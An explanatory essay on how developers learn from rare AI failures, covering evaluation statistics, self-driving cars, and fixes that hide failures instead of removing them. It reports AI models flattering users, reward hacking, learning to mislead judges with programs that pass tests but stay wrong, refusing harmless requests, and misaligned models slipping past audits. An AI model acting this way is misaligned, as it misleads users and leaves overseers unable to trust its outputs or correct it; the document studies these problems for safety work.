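# Learning from AI failures when only rare and unusual ones remain

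## How developers learn from failures, and why repetition matters

Developers make AI systems safer largely by learning from failures. They see the system do something wrong, find the cause, change the system, confirm that the failure has become rarer, and turn to the next one. The method is older than modern AI. *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995) sets out how suppliers to the US military should report, analyse and correct failures in hardware and its software. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* calls the same cycle the iterative design loop, and grants that it works well in most technical fields. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, relies on it as a matter of policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that theory alone will not predict every problem and that the company must also test its systems in the real world.

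Each of the four steps is easier when the failure happens many times. A developer can compare cases of a failure that happens every day and work to lower its rate, but can do neither with a failure that has happened only once. Fixing the common failures leaves the rare ones, so as a system improves, its developer has fewer failures to learn from. How, if at all, can a developer learn whether a system is safe when it seldom fails?

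### One conversation in a hundred

Suppose a developer runs a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. Parents ask it how much fever syrup to give a child. In one conversation in a hundred, the assistant mistakes a weight in pounds for one in kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the correct dose.

The developer will almost certainly see the mistake, because parents complain and it also turns up in an evaluation, a repeatable test that scores the assistant's behaviour on a set of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the basic structure as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The grader that applies this logic can be a short program that recalculates the dose, a second AI model that reads the answer, or a pharmacist, and each of them makes errors. In 1,000 typical conversations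 the developer should expect about ten wrong doses. The chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The developer may also pay people to type in odd units and misspelt drug names. This is a form of red-teaming, a deliberate search by people or programs for inputs that make a system fail.

Each wrong dose is an incident, an actual occurrence of harmful or clearly unwanted behaviour, whether in a test, inside the company or in public use. If a parent ignores the answer after checking it against the bottle, the incident is also a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. The confusion of pounds with kilograms is the failure mode, a distinct way the system goes wrong, so ten wrong doses caused by that confusion are ten incidents of one failure mode.

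*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how laws and databases define an incident. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm" events. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires injury or catastrophe, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The paper leaves open whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. Both counts are useful to a developer trying to learn, because the number of incidents shows how often the system fails and the number of failure modes shows how many separate problems remain.

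Near misses give developers more cases to learn from. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should use them to update evaluations and treat them as data about the whole system rather than as anecdotes, as many now do. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

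To find the cause, the developer compares the ten bad conversations with the 990 good ones and finds that all ten give the child's weight in pounds. OpenAI traced a real and far more harmless failure this way, after its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses in a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, a pattern that would not have shown in a handful of mentions. It led OpenAI to a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise, which the company had designed to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them.

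The developer then applies a mitigation, which is any change made to prevent a failure. The medicine assistant's developer could train it further on weights in pounds, or add a filter that recalculates every dose before the parent sees it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

The last step is to count the failures again. Say the developer found 100 wrong doses in 10,000 conversations before the change and eight in another 10,000 afterwards, a drop too large to be luck. The comparison works because the developer knows the exposure, the number of uses over which the failure could have occurred. If complaints fell because most parents had stopped using the assistant, the fall would not show that the change had worked. OpenAI's own count showed that mentions of goblins became rarer once the Nerdy personality had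 gone, then increased again in GPT-5.5, a model that had never had the personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI had to add a written instruction against them in its coding tool.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer run of such fixes, over 15 successive versions of Meta's chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On user traffic, false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, fell from over 20% to under 5%. Long blocks of unformatted text fell from over 10% of responses to under 5%. But on Meta's internal traffic, false refusals rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 before later versions brought them down to around 20%. When failure rates are this high, developers can see within a version or two that a problem has got worse or that a fix has worked.

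Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. It adds that more mature systems may need larger and harder evaluations to detect smaller effects.

### One conversation in ten million

The same assistant might also have a much rarer failure. A parent asks about two children by their nicknames and switches from English to Spanish halfway through, and the assistant swaps the children's doses. This happens once in ten million conversations.

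An evaluation of 1,000 conversations has one chance in 10,000 of containing a single case, and an evaluation of a million has about one chance in ten. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers may evaluate a model on thousands of examples and then release it to answer billions of queries a day. At ten million conversations a day, the medicine assistant would swap two children's doses about once a day. Public use would then produce plenty of cases, but they would happen to real families, and someone would still have to notice them.

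Here the grader's errors become the main obstacle. Suppose it catches every bad conversation and wrongly flags one good conversation in a thousand. In 10,000 conversations, it would raise 100 true alarms for the mistake with pounds and about ten false ones. In ten million conversations, it would raise one true alarm for the swapped doses and about 10,000 false ones.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in mental distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bad answers to those messages are rarer still. OpenAI compared the search for such conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Expert judgement did not settle which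 responses were bad, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. People do catch many failures that software overlooks. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. But developers can't rely on complaints alone, because people don't report errors they can't recognise. A parent who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine, for example, won't know to report a wrong one.

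Suppose a pharmacist spots one case and sends it to the developer. The developer has a single conversation with two languages, two nicknames, two medicines and forty messages. Any of these might be the cause, and there is no second case to help rule any of them out. The developer can rerun the conversation, changing one detail at a time, which helps if the failure recurs. But the failure may not recur, because these models' output varies from run to run.

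Changing the system is as easy as before, which is a little dangerous. Training on a corrected version of the conversation will probably fix the failure in that conversation, but the developer does not know whether it will prevent a similar failure for a family with three children who switch to Portuguese.

Confirming that the change worked is even harder. If it did nothing, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no swapped doses in the next ten million conversations, even with a perfect grader. Rerunning the original evaluation of 1,000 conversations wouldn't help, because the assistant would almost certainly have passed it before the change.

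Developers can make rare failures recur more often by testing on hard cases. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, chosen so that its models would still make mistakes. The earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 27% of them and the updated version in 92%, so the improvement was easy to see. However, OpenAI warns that such scores don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Substandard responses fell by 89% on this test, while OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic.

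Developers can also apply this loop to failures that no existing evaluation captured, if they catch them early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for very long tasks, that took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, changed the model and its safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. The replay is good evidence about those situations but weaker evidence about ones that had not yet come up.

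### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

People who discuss rare AI failures often call them heavy-tailed, and the word covers two different claims.

One claim is that a system has a few common failure modes and a long tail of very rare ones that together make up much of the remaining failure rate. Ten thousand modes as rare as the swapped doses would add up to one failure in every thousand conversations.

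*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) gathers evidence on how many failure modes there are and how often they occur. When 14 language models attempted a standard set of programming problems, two types of error accounted for 86.35% of the failures. Finer sorting could produce a longer list, because one of the two, AssertionError, generally means only that a program ran and failed a check, which can happen for any number of reasons. The paper also argues that, within a limited area of use, the number of serious failure modes grows much more slowly than the number of failures observed. This makes it easier to cover most failures but harder to find the remaining modes. If growth is logarithmic, finding each further batch of modes requires multiplying the total number of failures observed. For example, if 100 failures reveal ten modes and 1,000 reveal 15, it takes 10,000 to reveal 20.

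The other claim is that the severity of harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few incidents account for most of the total damage. If 999 incidents cost $100 each and one costs $10 million, the large one makes up 99% of the loss. A developer who has seen only the others will put the average cost of an incident at $100, when it is about $10,100, and will learn little about total harm by counting incidents. It is hard to say how well this describes AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that for most risks there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are.

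A system can have one of these properties without the other. The medicine assistant might have thousands of rare formatting faults that never hurt anyone. The mistake with pounds is a single common failure mode, but its severity could be heavy-tailed if one oversized dose left most children unharmed and harmed a few who had an undiagnosed illness. A long tail of failure modes is a reason to keep looking for new kinds of failure, while heavy-tailed severity is a reason to study the worst outcomes closely, even if only a few modes cause them.

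### Rare failures and failures that are hard to recognise

Rarity is also easy to confuse with a separate problem, the difficulty of recognizing a failure. Some rare failures are obvious. Meta's chat model occasionally repeated itself until it reached the length limit for a reply. Nie and colleagues found the prompts responsible by counting tokens, the word fragments a model produces, and their changes reduced the rate of these loops by 57.8% in live traffic. The same simple check would detect such a reply even if it occurred only once in ten million.

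Other failures are widespread but go unrecognised. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of leaded gasoline. A laboratory test could confirm that it made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became visible only after decades of large-scale use.

OpenAI had a much quicker version of this experience in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off,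 but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after it had reached all users. A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion, because people often like agreeable replies.

More exposure helps a developer find failures that are merely rare, but it doesn't help with a failure that the grader counts as a success, until someone changes the grader or asks a different question. A fix can even make matters worse by hiding such a failure instead of removing it. The swapped doses have both problems. They occur once in ten million conversations, and each answer, read by itself, is polite and well written, with a dose that would be correct for the other child.

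## Why fixing common failures leaves many rare ones

The medicine assistant confused pounds with kilograms in one in a hundred conversations and swapped two children's doses in one in ten million. A developer who fixes failures as they appear will almost certainly fix the unit confusion first, because it happens far more often. Across thousands of failure modes, fixing the common ones first leaves a higher proportion of rare ones, and a short calculation shows how much higher.

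### How failure modes survive testing

Suppose a failure mode occurs with probability r each time someone uses the system, and the developer fixes it for good the first time it appears. The mode remains unfixed after one use with probability 1 − r, and after n uses with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is about e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. A mode that occurs once in a million uses has a 37% chance of remaining unfixed after the first million uses, but only about one chance in 22,000 after ten million.

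A surviving mode adds r to the failure rate and a fixed one adds nothing, so on average each mode contributes r × exp(−rn). The sum over all the modes is the residual failure rate, the probability of failure per use that remains after the fixes so far:

residual failure rate after n uses ≈ Σ rᵢ exp(−rᵢn)

A system might have 10 failure modes that each occur once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 that each occur once in a million, and 100,000 that each occur once in a billion.

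| Uses so far | Residual failure rate | Failure modes fixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11% | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.047% | about 740 |
| 10 million | 0.0099% | about 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0090% | about 10,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.0037% | about 64,000 |

Fixing the failures found in the first million uses cuts the failure rate about 24-fold. Continuing to ten million uses cuts it by a little under 5-fold more. Between ten million and 100 million uses, the developer fixes another 8,500 failure modes, but this lowers the remaining failure rate by less than a tenth. The ten most common modes cause 90% of the original failures, so the first ten or so fixes prevent more failures than all the later ones combined. The once-in-a-billion modes cause fewer than 1% of failures at the start but nearly all of those that remain after ten million uses.

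Which of the remaining failure modes matter most depends on how much testing there has been. After n uses, a mode contributes most to the expected failure rate if it occurs about once in n uses. A more common mode has probably been found and fixed already, and a rarer one adds little. At that worst rate a mode contributes 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so N modes together contribute at most N/(en), whatever their individual rates. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, use this bound for ordinary software. In the example, the bound is almost 40 times too high after ten million uses but nearly exact after a billion, when the 100,000 rarest modes all occur at the worst rate. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, say that the bound can be extremely pessimistic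 but is in many cases within a factor of 3 to 10. Using it requires an estimate of N, which Bloomfield and Guerra get by working out how many faults each stage of a software project creates and how many its reviews and tests catch. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a language model, which learns most of its behaviour from data.

Bishop and Bloomfield list three assumptions behind the calculation: people keep using the system in the same way, someone notices and corrects every failure at once, and fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged. All three are doubtful for AI. People give a chat assistant new kinds of work as it improves, so a once-in-a-billion request can become common. Some failures go unnoticed however often they happen, which is a separate problem from rarity.

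Fixes can also do damage, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this damage has no upper limit. They see running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure as the only way to become confident in it. The risk matters more as testing goes on, because each fix achieves less. A developer who removes a once-in-a-billion failure but introduces a once-in-a-million one has undone the work of a thousand such fixes, at least until somebody finds the new failure.

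### How much failure rates vary in ordinary software

The rates in the example were round numbers chosen for convenience. The classic evidence that real faults differ this much comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's system software. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. Many of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. They were found because so many customers were running the software at once.

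Littlewood and Strigini say that about one third of the faults were this rare, while Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, says more than 60% were. Littlewood adds that Adams could count only the faults that people had reported, so the true share may be even higher. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from a relatively small number of common faults, found early in the software's life. Once the code had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait until a fault caused a failure before installing its fix, since each fix might introduce new errors.

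A system can have many rare failure modes and still be reliable. A thousand of Adams's 5,000-year faults would together cause one failure every five years on a given machine. Most offices could tolerate that rate, but whether it is acceptable elsewhere depends on what the failure does and how many machines are running.

Littlewood and Strigini show the slowdown in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than 4-fold. They report the same pattern throughout their own work, and their explanation matches the survival formula. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They think better statistical models wouldn't help much, because there is too little information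 about failures.

Some early models of software reliability assumed that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. *Software reliability* describes an experiment that measured each error's failure rate separately by running software repeatedly on newly generated inputs. The rates varied so widely that they invalidated many of the models then in use.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that fault rates vary because a program reaches much of its code only through a series of branches, each taken on only some runs. The chance of reaching a given line is therefore a product of many fractions. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. For several IBM and Stratus software products, the standard deviation of that curve, in natural logarithms, was between about 2.6 and 3.5. At a value of 3, the most common and rarest faults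 in the middle 95% differ in rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Spread should grow with complexity if this explanation is right, and a much smaller program, written for the European Space Agency, had a narrower spread.

Something similar may apply to the situations a language model encounters, although the model doesn't have branches of this kind. The dose swap required two children, two nicknames and a change of language, and each condition makes the combination rarer. This is a reason to expect failure rates in AI systems to vary widely, but the variation still has to be measured.

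### Self-driving cars and the heavy-tail ceiling

Developers of self-driving cars met the same problem on public roads. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated it with two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Each car drives a billion miles in testing and meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, so its testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Its testers see only 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

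The two cars start with the same failure rate but differ in whether their surprises repeat. Applying the survival formula to Koopman's numbers shows that, after 100 million miles, fixing each surprise when it first appeared would have cut the failure rate by 63% for the car with 100 kinds of surprise and by 0.1% for the other.

Koopman calls the resulting limit a heavy-tail ceiling, where "tail" refers to how rare the kinds of event are, not how severe. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. Koopman did not measure the tail. The car with 100,000 kinds of rare event is hypothetical, and his slide on the real distribution has a question mark after "heavy tail".

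Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe a further difficulty that arises even when the data include rare events. The events that matter are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them, a problem they call the curse of rarity. An average US driver, for example, crashes about 1.9 times per million miles. Training a network involves repeatedly estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust it. Miles of uneventful driving contribute nothing, on average, to the adjustment that would make the car safer, but they add random noise to the estimate.

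Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one example in a million is safety-critical, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the critical examples. Training only on the critical examples would reduce the variance, but someone has to decide which ones they are. Crashes alone are not enough, because the car also has to learn from near misses what a successful escape looks like.

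Robotaxi companies have since expanded to more vehicles, more miles and more cities. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* connects recent recalls and news reports with this growth, because a larger fleet meets more unusual situations. The number of failures can therefore rise even as the cars improve, so more recalls do not show that the cars have become more dangerous per mile. For example, if a fleet drives ten times as far and its failure rate per mile falls by a tenth, it will have nine times as many failures.

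Recalls are also a poor guide to the rarest failures. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that recalls and investigations by the US road-safety regulator typically concern vehicles that fail its technical standards. Less often, the regulator acts on a behaviour or design flaw that it can connect to a pattern of losses. The robotaxi incidents they list are much more varied. One car followed the front half of an articulated bus and hit the back half, another drove into wet concrete, and a group of cars became stranded when a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. A failure that happens once doesn't form a pattern, although investigators can sometimes find a common theme in crashes that differ in detail, as they did for at least 14 collisions between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles, which led to a recall.

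One of the recent troubles counts against the survival formula because it isn't rare. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. School buses are on the road every school day, so a shortage of cases can hardly be the whole explanation. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. That may make an error hard to correct through training. If so, even a common failure can persist after being seen many times, and the formula is too optimistic.

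Koopman believes that self-driving cars can face a practically infinite number of unusual situations, partly because familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a road worker about to turn the sign to "slow". He argues that companies have already accepted that they can't train for everything, since they employ remote assistants to help cars that can't handle a situation. Relying on assistants shifts part of the problem from fixing failures to detecting unfamiliar situations as they happen, so that the car can request help. This is difficult because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

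### When one fix removes many failures

The main objection to this argument is that developers can fix several failures at once. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. More training images of people in yellow could fix rare failures that might look separate, such as missing a child in a yellow raincoat and missing a road worker in a yellow vest, along with others that nobody had seen.

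The survival formula can account for this. Suppose the 100,000 once-in-a-billion modes in the example fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing any member of a family fixes the rest. Each family then behaves like a single mode that occurs once in ten million uses. After 100 million uses, the residual failure rate is about 0.0000005%, compared with 0.0090% if each mode had to be fixed separately. In general, when modes are equally rare and fall into families of 100, removing a given share of them takes one hundredth as many uses. Whether a long tail is a serious obstacle therefore depends heavily on how far fixes generalise.

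In the 2026 paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, devise ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small open language models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing. For each kind, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five evaluations, and the researchers kept another evaluation hidden from them. Models trained with the agents' top-ranked method scored better than the untrained model on all ten hidden evaluations.

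The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to most tests in which an AI auditor invented new scenarios. Some hidden evaluations were closer to the training than others. The prompt injection evaluation used a new setting, in which an agent used tools, while the power seeking evaluation used unseen games from a collection the agents were already working with.

When the agents worked on only one evaluation, however, their improvements largely failed to carry over to others. For prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection evaluations, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams of agents working on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model complies. Each team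 improved its own evaluation, but its winning method changed the average score on the others by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single bad conversation has even less variety than one of these evaluations, so there is little reason to expect a fix trained on it alone to prevent the other failures in its family.

Extra effort on the known evaluations may not improve generalisation much. For prompt injection, the median method improved by 6.2 points in the auditor's fresh scenarios, compared with 6.6 for the best method. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they checked only four methods for each of two kinds of failure.

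One reliable way to make a fix generalise is to have the model refuse more. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all their checks scored 21.61, and every version that scored between the two failed the same refusal check. Such a blunt fix can remove thousands of rare failures but add a common one, false refusals. That may be a good trade if the failures it prevents are severe enough, and false refusals are at least common enough to measure.

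The experiments provide less evidence about very rare failures. Chen and colleagues used evaluations with about 200 examples on average, and chose only those on which the untrained model scored below 90%. Such tests can show that training against common failures reduces other common failures, but not how it affects one that occurs once in a billion uses. The researchers name rare failures as a weakness of the approach, because without an evaluation the agents have nothing to improve.

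Fixes that generalise also leave behind mostly isolated failure modes, because they remove related ones together. Suppose half of the once-in-a-billion modes belong to families of 100 and the other half are unrelated to any others. After 100 million uses, the families are almost all gone, but the residual failure rate is still 0.0045%, half of what it would have been without any families. Nearly all of the remaining failures come from the isolated modes, which the developer has to remove one at a time.

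## When a fix hides a failure instead of removing it

A developer can remove an isolated failure mode only if someone notices it, and the survival formula holds only if someone notices it every time it occurs. Suppose users, testers and graders together recognise a failure mode only a fraction d of the times it occurs. A mode that occurs with probability r per use then has a probability of about exp(−rdn) of remaining unfixed after n uses, instead of exp(−rn).

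The medicine assistant might, for example, overlook a dangerous drug interaction once in 1,000 conversations, in answers so plausible that people recognise the mistake only one time in 10,000. The developer would learn of it about once in ten million conversations, which is as often as the assistant swaps two children's doses. But the overlooked interaction would cause 10,000 times as many bad answers.

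### What a falling failure count can mean

Suppose a system produces 100 visible failures per million uses and 10 hidden ones, which the developer's tests and graders count as successes. A good fix removes 99 of the visible failures and none of the hidden ones. A worse fix removes 50 of the visible failures and makes another 49 look like successes.

| Failures per million uses | Before | After the good fix | After the worse fix |
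|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 10 | 10 | 59 |
| Total | 110 | 11 | 60 |
| Hidden share | 9% | 91% | 98% |

The good fix reduces the failures the developer can see 100-fold but the true total only 10-fold, which is still a large improvement. A second fix that reduced visible failures another 100-fold would lower the total by only 9%.

The developer's usual count is the same after either fix. To tell the fixes apart, the developer needs a more accurate check than the usual grader, such as a panel of experts who examine a random sample of conversations. If the panel recognised every failure, it would find, on average, about one failure in 100,000 conversations after the good fix and six after the worse one. Few developers can pay experts to read that many conversations.

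### Wentworth's argument that iteration hides problems

John Wentworth thinks developers will often end up with fixes that hide failures (*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, 2022). He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can correct the errors, or they can write software that fails without sending a message. Some errors will disappear at first, but over time more and more problems will go undetected, and customers' experience will get worse while the dashboard shows fewer errors.

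Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they like. Raters systematically overlook some mistakes and approve of those answers as much as correct ones, so training can favour such mistakes. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and isn't very capable. Wentworth grants that RLHF will fix some problems in the short term, but calls it "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining ones harder to see.

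He also considers the objection that companies reward employees for hiding problems all the time, and the world has survived. He replies that such problems often come to light only after a disaster, and that with 20th-century technology it was hard for any disaster to wipe out humanity. With much more powerful AI, he thinks, the first visible failure could come too late. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where iteration fails, because humanity will probably survive the others.

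Readers of the essay objected that it treats iteration as either working or failing. They argued that human feedback may fix some problems while hiding others, and that there may be a wide middle ground in which finding failures a little earlier gives researchers time to develop better methods. Wentworth replies that companies will iterate without help from safety researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. Extra iteration would then matter only if the outcome were very close, which he considers unlikely.

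The numerical example partly supports the objection. Even the worse fix lowers the true total from 110 failures per million uses to 60, so the system is safer, at least if the failures are equally severe. But the developer can then see only one in 60 of the remaining failures, which leaves little to learn from. How much that matters depends on whether the developer can make the hidden failures visible again. Wentworth regards making them visible as one of the main ways to make progress, which is why he values interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

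### Whether training on approval hides mistakes in practice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested small language models before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long stories and solved programming problems, and human judges had three minutes to assess each answer or ten to assess each program. After RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 points for programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. The rate at which judges accepted incorrect work also rose, by about 24 points for answers and 18 for programs.

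The programming task shows how this can happen. Judges in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests but were harder to read and still partly wrong.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the software cut the stories so short that the model could seldom work out the correct answer, because 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify it. The reward model, a second model that scored the answers during training, didn't see the stories, so it couldn't identify which answers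 were correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with the full stories, a newer base model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling while the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other two set-ups. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall, so the original result seems fragile. They still accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

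The corrected experiment is evidence against Wentworth's harsher claims, since training on a reward learned from human preferences made the model more accurate when it had the information it needed to be right. But developers may still face a situation like the one in the original version. If a task is too hard for the grader to check, the grader can reward only what looks correct, even if the software has no bugs.

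### Anthropic's case for iterating with many audits

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) assumes that developers will have to rely on trial and error to deal with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and proposes a way to make this safer. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel, such as interpretability and red-teaming. If an audit reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training to a point before the problem arose and tries again with a changed process. Once the audits reveal no more warning signs, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it.

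Rewinding is meant to treat the cause of a failure instead of covering up its first symptom. For example, Anthropic reports that tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. Changes to the training partly solved the problem.

The proposal depends on the predictions that the cycle will end after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which passes will very probably be aligned. Anthropic argues that no single audit is reliable enough, but that half a dozen good ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in AI systems about as capable as human experts. It reports having seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, but it covers only misalignment that someone has noticed.

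When a developer keeps training models until one passes its audits, a long run of failures is a reason to suspect the model that finally passes. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and miss one misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the developer will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. With the same audits, if only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, the developer will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes has about a 50% chance of being misaligned.

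This calculation also assumes that the audits stay equally good. Anthropic acknowledges that each cycle puts some selection pressure on them, because the developer keeps changing the training until the audits find nothing. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the audits Anthropic lists might be able to run the cycle thousands of times, while one with only two or three could, with bad luck, go wrong after a handful. These numbers are judgements, and Anthropic offers no measurements to support them.

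Gradual progress would help, because developers could then see clumsy forms of a failure before a more capable model produced subtle ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses this argument to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers. According to the report, earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous aims across such heavy use, so somebody would probably have noticed signs of any they had. Nobody did, which suggests that models trained in a similar way also lack such aims. But Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor by more than earlier models had.

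Wentworth also lists a sudden jump in capabilities as a reason iteration might fail, and *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that its assumptions will weaken once models reason much better than people. So part of the disagreement is about how much more capable each new model will be than the last one whose failures developers understood.

### Why several audits may miss the same failure

Half a dozen imperfect audits offer strong protection only if they tend to miss different things. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

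Intermediate cases can be almost as bad. Suppose a developer has six audits, each of which misses one misaligned model in ten. If they miss independently, about one misaligned model in a million gets past all six. But suppose one misaligned model in 100 is of a kind that none of the six can detect, and they miss the others independently. Each audit still misses one in ten overall, so testing them separately would reveal nothing unusual, but together they miss about one in 100. A seventh audit would be almost useless unless it could detect that kind.

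Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making models safer against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities. Three methods that are easy to add to current training, including RLHF, shared five of the seven weaknesses. Methods based on a model's internal representations had a different pattern of weaknesses. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Their analysis is theoretical and exploratory, and it deliberately excludes safety evaluations, so it applies to audits only by analogy, though audits can also share weaknesses.

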